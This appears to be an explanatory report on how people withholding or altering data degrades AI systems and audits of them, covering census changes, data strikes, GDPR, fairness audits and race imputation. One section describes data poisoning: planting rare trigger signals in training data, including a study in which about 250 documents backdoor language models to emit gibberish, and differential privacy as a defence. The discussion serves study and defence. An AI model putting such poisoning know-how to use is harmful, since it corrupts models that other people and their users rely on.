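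The Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each state". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that living in a state can involve some element of allegiance to it. It relies on a 1992 Supreme Court case that let the government count federal employees posted abroad as residents of their home states. But that ruling allowed officials to include people who were away, and using it to exclude people who are present goes considerably further.

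A refugee who answered every census question honestly would be left out of the apportionment total, just like one who avoided the census. The tax test might also miss citizens who have moved recently and anyone who has stopped filing returns. Census advocates told NPR that the proposal may discourage people from taking part even if it never takes effect (*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026).

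Dropping the race questions would make such losses harder to measure. The bureau can report that it missed 4.99% of Hispanic people only because it has both a count of Hispanic people and an independent estimate to compare it with. It could try to fill in race from older censuses and other records, but those would be weakest for babies and recent arrivals. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) notes that the American Community Survey could go on asking about race. However, that survey does not count the population, and statisticians adjust its results to match the census. (Its latest release has been held up by new restrictions on privacy methods.)

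The proposal was still not law in early December 2026, when the timeline kept by Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition that campaigns against the changes, listed no final rule. The public submitted 149,928 comments before the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the administration to adopt the proposal largely unchanged after a last White House review. Marcum doubts that enough Republicans in Congress would vote to override a veto, and thinks a lawsuit or, more probably, the next president will stop the rule. The bureau must send Congress its list of topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have little more than a year to redesign and test the forms.

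## How does evasion degrade an AI system?

People can weaken an AI system by staying out of its data, supplying altered data, or changing their behavior because they know the system is judging them. The size of a group doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. A hundred people who alter their data in the same way can sometimes affect a model more than thousands who withhold theirs. In at least one industry, people who opted out of tracking seem to have made the remaining data more useful.

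### When both people need the app

During the COVID-19 pandemic many governments released contact-tracing apps. The app kept a temporary record of other users who had been close by, and warned them if its owner later reported an infection. It could record a contact only if both people had it. If a share p of the population uses such an app, and users are spread evenly, the share of contacts it covers is:

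p × p = p²

So 60% uptake covers 36% of contacts, and 20% uptake covers only 4%. Each additional refusal also reduces coverage more when uptake is high. Going from 61% to 60% loses 1.2% of all contacts, while going from 21% to 20% loses 0.4%.

Actual uptake was often low. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*, a Dutch study, cites download rates of 32–45% in countries such as Germany, Switzerland and Finland, and 15–19% in Spain, Italy and France. By the formula, the apps covered about 10–20% of contacts in the first group and 2–4% in the second.

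Users are not spread evenly. Suppose uptake is 20% overall, but 40% in one half of the population and zero in the other, and the two halves never meet. The app then covers 16% of contacts in the first half and none in the second, or 8% overall. That is twice what the formula predicts, but half the population has no protection.

A contact-tracing app can help even when coverage is low, though simulations disagree about how much. In *Improvement of Contact Tracing with Citizen's Distributed Risk Maps*, an app with 20% uptake made almost no difference. But a Dutch model cited in *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* found that the same uptake did more than manual tracing. Just over 30% of the UK population downloaded the National Health Service app, which implies it covered about a tenth of contacts. Yet *Characteristics Influencing Support for the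 National Health Service COVID-19 App* cites an estimate that it prevented about a million cases and 10,000 deaths in England and Wales in its first year. One warning can stop a whole chain of infections, so the benefit may be much larger than the share of contacts covered suggests.

Losses multiply in the same way when a system needs several records of one person. The housing agent might have to find each tenant in three registers that each contain 90% of people. If the gaps are unrelated, it will find only 73% of tenants in all three. If the same people are missing from every register, it will find 90%, but the other 10% will not be in any of them.

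### Data strikes

A recommender system uses what people have rated, bought or watched to predict what each user will like. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated what would happen if some users withheld that data. It used two sets of film ratings, one with a million ratings from about 6,000 people and the other 20 times as large. In a strike, people deleted their data but kept using the site as guests, so they saw films ranked by average rating. In a boycott, they stopped using the site.

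The researchers measured the share of users' highly rated films that the system put at the top of their lists. With everyone's data, the smaller system scored 77.4%. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, mostly because the people who left no longer received recommendations. A strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%.

Ranking films by average rating, with no personalisation, already scored about 76%, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalisation despite its seemingly small effect on the score. Vincent and colleagues argue that this small margin is worth a lot of money to a company like Netflix.

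| Benefit of personalisation lost when 30% of users strike | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger dataset, the strikers themselves bore most of the 37% loss, because they made up 30% of users and gave up personalisation entirely. Other users didn't lose as much as they had on the smaller dataset until 77% of users went on strike. This is probably because a large dataset contains many people with similar tastes, so the system can learn from the remaining users what it can't learn from the strikers. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would presumably be even harder to hurt this way.

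Strikes did more damage when the strikers resembled each other. When half of the women withheld their data, the score fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When half of the under-18s did so, the effect on other under-18s was nine times the effect on older users. Hence a strike by horror fans could make a site worse for horror fans while its overall score hardly moved. (The pattern was not universal. A strike by half of the artists slightly improved the recommendations for other artists.)

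These simulations assume that the company retrains its model without the strikers' old data. A company that kept using a model it had already trained would lose less at first.

### Planting a signal

Altering data can be much more powerful than withholding it if people coordinate. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presented the first general theory of this idea. Its main example is a freelancing platform where a model predicts each person's skills from their résumé. A group of freelancers wants the model to predict "web developer" for any résumé that contains an unusual dash.

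The group controls a share α of the firm's training data. Each member adds the dash, which is the signal, to her résumé. If she can, she also changes her label, the skill recorded for her in the training data, to the target skill, "web developer". The firm trains its model on the group's data and everyone else's unchanged data, without knowing who belongs to the group. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that adding the dash to an ordinary résumé makes the trained model predict the target skill.

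For a single group that can change both the résumé and the label, success is at least:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) × (1 − α)/α

This is the form in which Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, state the result. (Hardt and colleagues corrected the ε terms of their original version in 2024.) The terms are:

- ξ is how common the signal is in ordinary data. A dash that nobody else uses has a ξ of zero.
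- Δ is how far the target label trails the most likely label among ordinary examples that carry the signal. If people who use the dash are usually database administrators, Δ is large and the group has more to overcome.
- ε is how far the firm's model may fall short of the best possible model for its data.
- (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary examples for each altered one.

A small group needs a rare signal for the formula to guarantee a high success rate. Each altered résumé strengthens the model's association between the dash and "web developer", and only ordinary résumés that happen to contain the dash can weaken it. Suppose the group controls 0.5% of the data, so there are 199 ordinary résumés for each altered one, and let Δ be 0.5 and ε be zero. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the dash, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. If one in 100 contains it, the guaranteed success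 rate falls to 0.5%.

A worse model, with a larger ε, is harder to control because it picks up the patterns in its data, including planted ones, less reliably.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory with 25,000 training résumés, ten IT skills and more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model. Groups that changed both text and labels controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. More training made the model easier to control, as predicted.

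Groups may not be able to change the label, though, because a platform may decide what to record as a freelancer's skills. Groups that could change only the text had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was between 1% and 5% of all résumés. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but not reliably make it the top one.

A planted signal changes the model's output without necessarily making the model less accurate overall. Most résumés don't contain the dash, so a firm that checks only average accuracy may not notice its effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a music experiment in which users promoted a song by coordinating changes to their playlists, while other people's recommendations stayed largely the same.

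Organising such a group is harder than you might expect from its small size. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group of 0.25% of users with 10% noise in their execution did better than a group twice as large with 40% noise. Separate groups can also weaken each other. Battiloro and colleagues add a second penalty to the formula, which grows when other groups use the same signal for a different target, such as when one set of freelancers uses the dash to mean "web developer" and another uses it to mean "database administrator". Groups with the same target don't add to this penalty.

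Most falsification lacks this coordination. The West Germans who made up census answers in 1987 added noise, because one person's invented journey to work was unrelated to the next person's. A model trained on such data would be less accurate, but nobody would control the result.

### Larger models and defences

For larger language models, the number of altered documents may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As few as 250 altered documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger, even though the larger ones trained on 20 times more clean data. The theory of planted signals offers an explanation. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the group's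 share drops out of the formula.

The figure of 250 may not apply in every case. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat, and the largest current models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to inserted gibberish and unexpected French depended on how far training had progressed as well as on the model's size. A trigger that produces gibberish also does no harm until someone uses it, and it does little to help someone who wants a fairer decision.

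Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a real campaign in which volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia articles to add sourced information about animal welfare. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so they were neither falsification nor obfuscation, but they could affect a model in the same way, through its training data. The researchers further trained a small language model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten passages that most influenced the model's answers to questions about animal welfare came from the campaign. On general questions about the same companies and people, the campaign's passages were no more influential than expected by chance.

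The paper concludes that a small campaign "measurably shapes" how language models handle its topic. That goes too far. Half of the passages in this experiment came from the campaign, whereas in the training data of a commercial model they would be a minute fraction. The only animal welfare passages in the test were the campaign's own, so other writing on the subject might have had the same effect. And the researchers measured how well a model predicted text, not what a chatbot told anyone. (One of them belongs to the group that made the edits.)

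Firms can defend themselves against planted signals, but doing so makes their models less accurate. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. During training, the software caps how much each example can change the model, then adds random noise to the combined change. In tests on résumés, images and bank marketing records, stronger privacy meant that a group needed more members for its planted signal to work. It also reduced the model's accuracy, so a firm could not shut out a large group this way and stay competitive.

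Differential privacy normally protects people from the firm, but here it also makes it harder for them to influence the firm collectively. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that companies use it to block collective action, although they think some might use privacy as a pretext for doing so.

People can also alter what they submit to a trained model without touching its training data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) considers users who work together to find a change to their inputs that corrects the model's mistakes about them. Defences can stop them but again reduce accuracy, and a platform might prefer the corrected predictions anyway. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), inspired by TikTok readers who organised to promote marginalised authors, describes users who give niche books more attention than their own tastes would suggest. This kind of resistance can even benefit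 a platform that profits from engagement.

### Gaming a rule, and paying for other people's gaming

A person acting alone cannot usually change a model, but she may be able to change what it records about her. Computer scientists call the resulting problem strategic classification, and study it as a game in which the institution moves first by publishing a rule. Each person then compares what she would gain from a better decision with the cost of changing her features, the facts that the rule uses. In the version by Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, a person with features x who changes them to x′ receives:

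f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if the institution accepts her and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of the change. She makes the change if it gets her accepted and costs no more than 1.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose records suggest at least a 50% chance of repaying. Applicants can make their records look better without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by opening credit lines they don't need. Suppose they can raise their apparent chance of repaying by up to 20 percentage points before the cost exceeds what the loan is worth to them. Someone whose real chance is only 30% can then get a loan.

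If the lender expects this, it can raise the threshold to 70%. Only people whose real chance is at least 50% can afford to reach it, so the lender's decisions are accurate again. But a woman with a 60% chance, who would have got the loan under the old rule without changing anything, must now spend 0.5 on cosmetic changes. If she thinks that is dishonest and leaves her records alone, the lender turns her down.

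Milli and colleagues define "social burden" as the average cost qualified people must incur to be accepted. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, an institution cannot exceed the ordinary threshold's accuracy without increasing this burden.

The burden may also fall unequally. Suppose the same changes are twice as hard for people in another group, perhaps because they have less time or worse advice. They can gain only ten points, so the lender now rejects everyone in that group whose real chance of repaying is between 50% and 60%, although they are good risks. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) cites a proof that subsidizing the changes for a disadvantaged group can sometimes leave that group worse off. The institution can respond to the subsidy by changing its rule again.

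The model oversimplifies in some ways. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely know the exact rule or calculate the best response. Some of the changes people make are also real improvements, such as paying off a debt. But the main point, that measures against evasion also burden honest people, applies well beyond lending. If a council starts demanding six months of bank statements because a few people hide their savings, an honest tenant has to find the statements too, and may lose her claim if she can't.

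### When predictions change what they predict

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a more general idea, performative prediction, in 2020. A prediction is performative if using it changes the thing it predicts. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source and the developer looks for the model that fits them best. In performative prediction, each model θ produces its own data, D(θ), because people respond to it. The developer then has to minimise the model's average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

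average error of θ on D(θ)

Strategic classification is a special case of predictions changing the data, in which people weigh the benefits of responding against the drawbacks. Predictions can also change the data when nobody is trying to deceive the system. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it.

Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the model on recent data. The lender would find that applicants just above 50% now default more often, raise its threshold, and then see applicants adapt again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this cycle settles if people's responses to the model are weak enough relative to how sharply its error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. The model is then the best one for the data it produces, a state called performative stability. A different model, which would produce different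 data, might still do better, but retraining alone may not find it.

Avoidance fits this framework too. If a city used clinic records to predict who needed help, and people thought the police could see the predictions, Brayne's findings suggest that some patients would stop coming. The next model would be trained only on the records of those who still came, and its predictions might make the neighbourhood look healthier than before.

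The housing agent could cause a similar problem on its own. If it treats a missing phone number as a sign of fraud and tenants find out, an honest tenant who dislikes being called may enter her neighbour's number. The agent then loses the clue it was relying on and cannot reach her either.

### When opting out makes the data cleaner

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally required websites to get people's consent before tracking them. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2022) examined how this affected a company that predicts whether visitors to travel websites will buy anything. The company recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. The researchers compared websites in major European countries with websites where the law did not apply, before and after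 it took effect.

The company observed 12.5% fewer consumers as a result of the law, so people evidently used their new right to refuse. But the remaining consumers were 8% more trackable, meaning the company saw the same cookie again more often. Its predictions did not become significantly worse. Advertising revenue fell at first, but advertisers then bid more for each remaining consumer, and the overall fall was small enough to be due to chance.

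Aridor and colleagues think the explanation is mostly that privacy-conscious people switched to opting out. Before the law, many of them deleted their cookies or browsed privately, so the company counted each of them as a new person on every visit. For example, out of ten customers, eight might keep their cookies and return several times, while the other two visit five times each and delete their cookies every time. The company would see 18 apparent people, only eight of whom ever come back. If the two opt out, the company loses their ten misleading records and sees eight people, all of whom come back.

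People seem to have switched from obfuscation to refusal, which did the company less harm. The switch may also have reduced the privacy of people who consented, because their records were no longer mixed with as many false ones. Whether that hurts them depends on how the company uses their data. They may see more relevant advertisements, or a travel site may learn how much more it can charge them.

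This was one company in one industry, and not every website obeyed the law. Others may have lost more. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) cites a study in which the law reduced websites' revenue by up to 13.2%. It also reports that under an American scheme that let advertisers track people unless they opted out, only 0.23% of advertisements went to people who had opted out. Advertisers lost almost nobody's data, so the scheme could hardly have hurt them. The European law required consent for tracking, so doing nothing counted as a refusal.

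The GDPR changed what firms collected as well as what individuals allowed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) followed 294 publishers over 32 months and found that the law reduced the number of trackers on the sites of publishers it covered. When a publisher removes a tracker from its site, the tracker can no longer collect data there on any visitor, including those who would have clicked "accept".

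### Inferring what people withhold

A system may not need a person's data if it has data on people like her. A tenant can refuse to disclose her rent, but if 40 neighbours in identical flats have disclosed theirs, the housing agent can estimate hers quite well. In 2018 Californian police identified Joseph DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", with the help of DNA that distant relatives had uploaded to genealogy services, though he had never uploaded his own.

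Refusing to share data protects people less when other people's data already reveal a lot about them, so they have less reason to refuse. As Aridor and colleagues note, economists have argued that a person's own data are then worth less, both to the firm and to her as something to protect. Firms can then buy data cheaply and collect more than is good for society, and each person who shares data makes privacy harder for others to keep.

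But inference works only if the absent person resembles the people in the data in the relevant way, and missing people often don't, which is why nonresponse bias arises. Suppose the 40 neighbours have written tenancy agreements and the silent tenant pays cash to a landlord who overcharges her. The agent will estimate a normal rent and perhaps award her too little. Silence therefore protects a person's privacy only if she differs from her neighbours, and that difference also puts her at risk of a wrong decision.

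### Who bears the loss?

Suppose 100,000 tenants claim help with their rent, and a random 1,000 of them withhold a detail that the agent uses only to learn general patterns. This barely affects the system. The margin of error on an average grows by about half a percent, and the agent can estimate the missing details from similar tenants.

If the agent needs the detail for each award, the same 1,000 people mainly hurt themselves, because their claims stop while the other 99,000 go through as before. The strikers on the larger film dataset were in much the same position, although they lost only good recommendations.

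Now suppose that all 1,000 rent from the same bad landlord, who has told them not to disclose their rent. The average still barely moves, but the agent can no longer detect what that landlord is doing, however much data it has on other tenants. Evasion seriously degrades a system when the missing people differ from everyone else and the system has no other source of data on them. It also does so when the system has to link several people or records, as in contact tracing, or when people coordinate on a signal so rare that little other data competes with it.

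Damage to a system does not always hurt its operator. A film site loses money when dissatisfied users leave, so it has a reason to find out why. A council saves money when a benefit claimant gives up, even though its system has failed at its purpose. The system's average accuracy may also rise if the people who give up had the most complicated cases.

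## What does withdrawal do to the oversight of AI?

People who check an AI system usually need the same kind of records as the system itself. To find out whether the housing agent makes more mistakes about disabled tenants than about others, an auditor has to know which tenants are disabled and what each award should have been. To trace a harm, such as an eviction after a wrongly refused claim, the auditor has to follow one tenant from the decision to the eviction. A tenant who complains has to identify herself and the decision. None of this is possible for people who have stayed out of the records.

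### An audit that misses a fifth of the people in need

Suppose 1,000 people in a city need help with their rent, and 200 of them have withdrawn from every record the council holds. The housing agent finds 80% of the other 800, or 640 people. An auditor who uses the council's records sees 640 successes among 800 people and reports that the agent finds 80% of those in need. The true figure is 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. In general:

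true rate = coverage × rate among people in the data + (1 − coverage) × rate among people who withdrew

Here that is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 0%, and the auditor can measure only the 80% rate among people in the data.

Comparing groups may not reveal the problem. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into two equal groups, and most of those who withdrew are in the second.

| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
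|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Withdrew | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| In the data | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Found by the agent | 384 | 256 | 640 |
| Rate the auditor sees | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| True rate | 76.8% | 51.2% | 64% |

The auditor concludes that the agent serves both groups equally well, although it reaches about three-quarters of one and half of the other. Trends can mislead her too. If 100 of the 160 people the agent missed lose patience and drop out of the records, she will see 640 successes among 700 people, or 91%, and the agent will seem to have improved even though it has helped no one new.

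*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors also examine how people gain access to a system, because error rates among current applicants cannot show who never applied. For this, auditors need an outside estimate of who should be among the applicants.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses such an estimate for Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search platform to shortlist job seekers for employers. The agency's data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so a simple check of the overall results would have found nothing wrong. But the national labour force survey showed that people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's active workforce, and the agency's data contained none of them, which no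 comparison between candidates could have revealed.

Nobody knows why older people were missing from the dataset. They may not have registered, staff or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have cut them from the data. The gap is therefore not evidence that they avoided the agency, but an auditor would have found the same gap if they had. The auditor would still miss a worker who avoided both the agency and the labour force survey.

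### Who is missing from incident reports and appeals?

People who avoid records probably also report fewer incidents and make fewer appeals, because both put their names on file. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Most decisions are never appealed. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. According to KFF, patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. An overseer who counted only successful appeals would probably miss many wrong refusals. People who don't appeal may be too ill or may not know that they can, and most have nothing to hide.

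A closer parallel comes from Milwaukee. In 2016 the sociologist Matthew Desmond and colleagues reported that residents made fewer emergency calls, especially in Black neighbourhoods, after the press revealed that police officers had beaten an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude. Michael Zoorob reanalysed the figures in 2020 and disputed the finding.

Collections of AI incidents have a similar gap. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 disputes from a public incident database, news reports and academic work. They included a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands, and they acknowledge that quieter harms are less likely to appear. This suited their purpose, but a regulator who relied on such a collection would learn little about people who never came forward. None of these sources compares complaint rates between people who avoid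 records and everyone else.

### The dispute over demographic data

Even when people are in the data, an auditor often cannot compare groups because nobody recorded who belongs to which. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people working on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies. Almost all called the lack of demographic data a significant barrier. Their companies usually had data on gender and age, but rarely on race outside hiring, health care and parts of finance.

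The interviewees gave several reasons. Privacy law made legal teams cautious, and some lawyers feared that evidence of discrimination would be used in a lawsuit against the company. US lenders must collect applicants' race for mortgages but are rarely allowed to for other loans. Companies also worried about how asking would look to a public that already distrusted them with data. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no, and a typical worry was "what are you not showing me?"

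Missing data can therefore mean that people refused to answer or that nobody asked them. In hiring, the second seems to matter more. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and employers had decided whether pymetrics could ask. At a large employer that did ask, described in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), only 7% of applicants outside its campus recruitment withheld their race or had it missing. Optional surveys do much worse. LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, according to Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*

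These gaps affect what an auditor can find. Across all the pymetrics applications with race recorded, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rough threshold for discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. The other 974 positions had too little data to test.

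New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors leave out small groups. Auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so they must leave out people who did not report it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. They may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, a rule that *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) criticises for removing groups the law should protect. Suppose Native Americans are 3% of a firm's applicants, and half of them leave the race question blank while everyone else answers it. The group then falls to about 1.5% of the usable data, and the auditor may exclude the whole group, including those who answered.

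### Europe's exception for finding bias

European law normally bars organisations from using sensitive data, such as data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. *It's complicated* (2025) describes how this makes it hard to check an AI system for bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act therefore let the providers of high-risk AI systems (the firms that develop them) use such data to detect and correct bias, but it did not cover deployers (the organisations that use the systems). If an Irish council had bought the housing agent, the developer, but not the council, could have relied on Article 10(5) to test it for racial bias.

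The European Commission proposed a wider exception in November 2025. Parliament asked for stricter conditions, in line with an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and AI systems that are not high-risk.

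An organisation may use the exception only if this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict who can see the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias has gone or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias.

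Two of these safeguards could make independent oversight harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties may keep the data from an outside auditor, who would have to rely on totals from the organisation. Totals can still be useful. *Access Denied* (2025) mentions a case against the government in which a statistical assessment served as evidence of indirect discrimination, even though the auditors could not query the public system or see the data behind its predictions. The duty to delete is a bigger problem because bias can change, and an auditor who wanted to check again would need new data. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022.

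The legal right to collect data also achieves little if nobody has time to use it. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang, Groth and their colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. None reported that their organisation had a unified set of tools for bias checks that would satisfy the AI Act, and most improvised. One engineer said of a model that worked badly for some groups, "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live." The pressure to fix such models has also eased, because the same 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

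### Does collecting the data expose people?

An auditor could use a file showing which tenants are gay or Roma to prove discrimination, but a blackmailer or a hostile government could also use it to find those tenants. Some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues worried about leaks. The AI Act's limits on reuse offer protection, but legislatures can repeal them. Immigrants in the United States gave the tax office their addresses under a policy that a later government reversed.

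However, people who are missing from the figures will find it harder to prove that a system discriminates against them. Which of the two risks is greater depends on the attribute. Using age or sex in an audit adds little danger, since the council already holds both. Collecting immigration status is much more dangerous, because a leak could lead to deportation. The people most at risk would probably leave the question blank or lie, so the auditor would create a dangerous file and still not get reliable results.

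An audit may not need complete data for every purpose. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how often hiding race and sex labels changed which method of reducing bias an audit recommended. Hiding the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed it in 53.8%. Unstable results should therefore not all be blamed on missing data. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for reducing bias and kept them for measuring the results. Real auditors often lack labels for both steps, and Tomar did not test what happens when people are missing from the data entirely.

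### Inferring race from a name and address

When American auditors do not have self-reported race, they often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables of which races are common among people with each surname, and of where people of each race live. The probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r is proportional to:

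P(r given s) × P(g given r)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. Three in every 100,000 Black Americans live in a particular neighbourhood, compared with one in every 100,000 White Americans. A person with that surname who lives there is then three times as likely to be Black as White, so the probability that they are Black is 75%. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surnames have nothing to do with location. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that this is not strictly true, since the surname Kim is more common among Asian Americans in places such as Los Angeles's Koreatown.

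*STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, gives BISG's error rate on Florida voter records as 15.1%. It also cites a study in which such errors distorted the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. Accuracy varies greatly between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) used patient records to test a version of BISG that also considers first names. On a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, this version scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

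The errors also follow a pattern. Argyle and Barber's *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2023) found that BISG most often misclassified people from minorities as White if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. An auditor of a bank could therefore count some of the best-off Black borrowers as White and overstate the gap in approvals. Purely random errors would understate it, because mixing two groups makes them look more alike. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) describes how the method also misclassifies women who take the surname of a husband of another race. If those women differ from others of their own race in what the auditor is measuring, the errors will not cancel out.

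Census avoidance makes surname-based estimates of race less accurate. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname tables omit many of their rarer names. A family that hides from the census therefore slightly weakens later audits of banks and employers. The tables would also go out of date if the government dropped race from the census, as it has proposed.

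### Does inference override a refusal?

Practitioners disagree about whether it is acceptable for an auditor to estimate a tenant's race after she has ticked "prefer not to say". One told Andrus and colleagues that their organisation would not infer race without fully informed consent, while others thought that estimates for a whole group might avoid some of the problem.

LinkedIn tries to do the latter. It combines BISG with its survey answers, calculates each member's probabilities only during a test, encrypts them and keeps only the totals. It never assigns a race to anyone, and members can opt out of the measurement. Britain's statistics office faced a related choice when it compiled ethnicity data from administrative records (ONS, 2021). For 2.7 million people (5.0% of the population it was describing), the most recent answer was a refusal, and the office recorded that refusal instead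 of using an answer they had given earlier.

Inference overrides a tenant's refusal to state her race if the institution attaches an inferred race to her file, because officials then hold what she declined to tell them. A group estimate that nobody can trace back to her is much easier to defend, particularly if she can also opt out of it, although the auditor then has to consider how people who opt out differ from those who don't. Neither approach helps with the 200 people who withdrew in the earlier example, because BISG needs a name and an address and the council has neither for them.

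### Evasion and complaints

Suppose the housing agent wrongly cuts a tenant's award. She could appeal, or she could leave her working son off the next form to make up the money. The council has to answer an appeal, but if she leaves out her son, it has a false record and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Pi and colleagues call the first response contestation and the second resistance. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom accountability means that an organisation has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. People who contest a decision put themselves in that person's position by making a demand of a particular organisation. People who resist a system work around it, so they don't usually give anyone a claim to answer. Open refusal can be contestation or resistance. The West Germans who boycotted the census in 1983 were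 contesting it, because they told the government what they wanted.

Complaints often fail, though. The organisations in the 43 disputes denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could sue, defended the algorithm, kept it secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Idaho called the formula behind its Medicaid budgets a trade secret. The people affected argued instead that they had been denied a fair chance to challenge cuts to their care. In 2017 they won a replacement for the formula, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026. By contrast, the British government withdrew its 2020 exam-grading algorithm the same year. The harm to students was obvious, and teachers' assessments were available as an alternative.

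Bringing a complaint also makes a person more legible. To challenge the cut, the tenant may have to produce bank statements and explain who lives with her. If her son is in the country illegally, keeping him hidden may be safer than challenging the cut. Public-interest groups can sometimes bring a complaint on behalf of people in her position, but they need to know that those people exist.

### Can an overseer measure evasion?

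The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers can complain or leave, and a firm can learn from either. For AI, this suggests that a rise in evasion is evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody says what.

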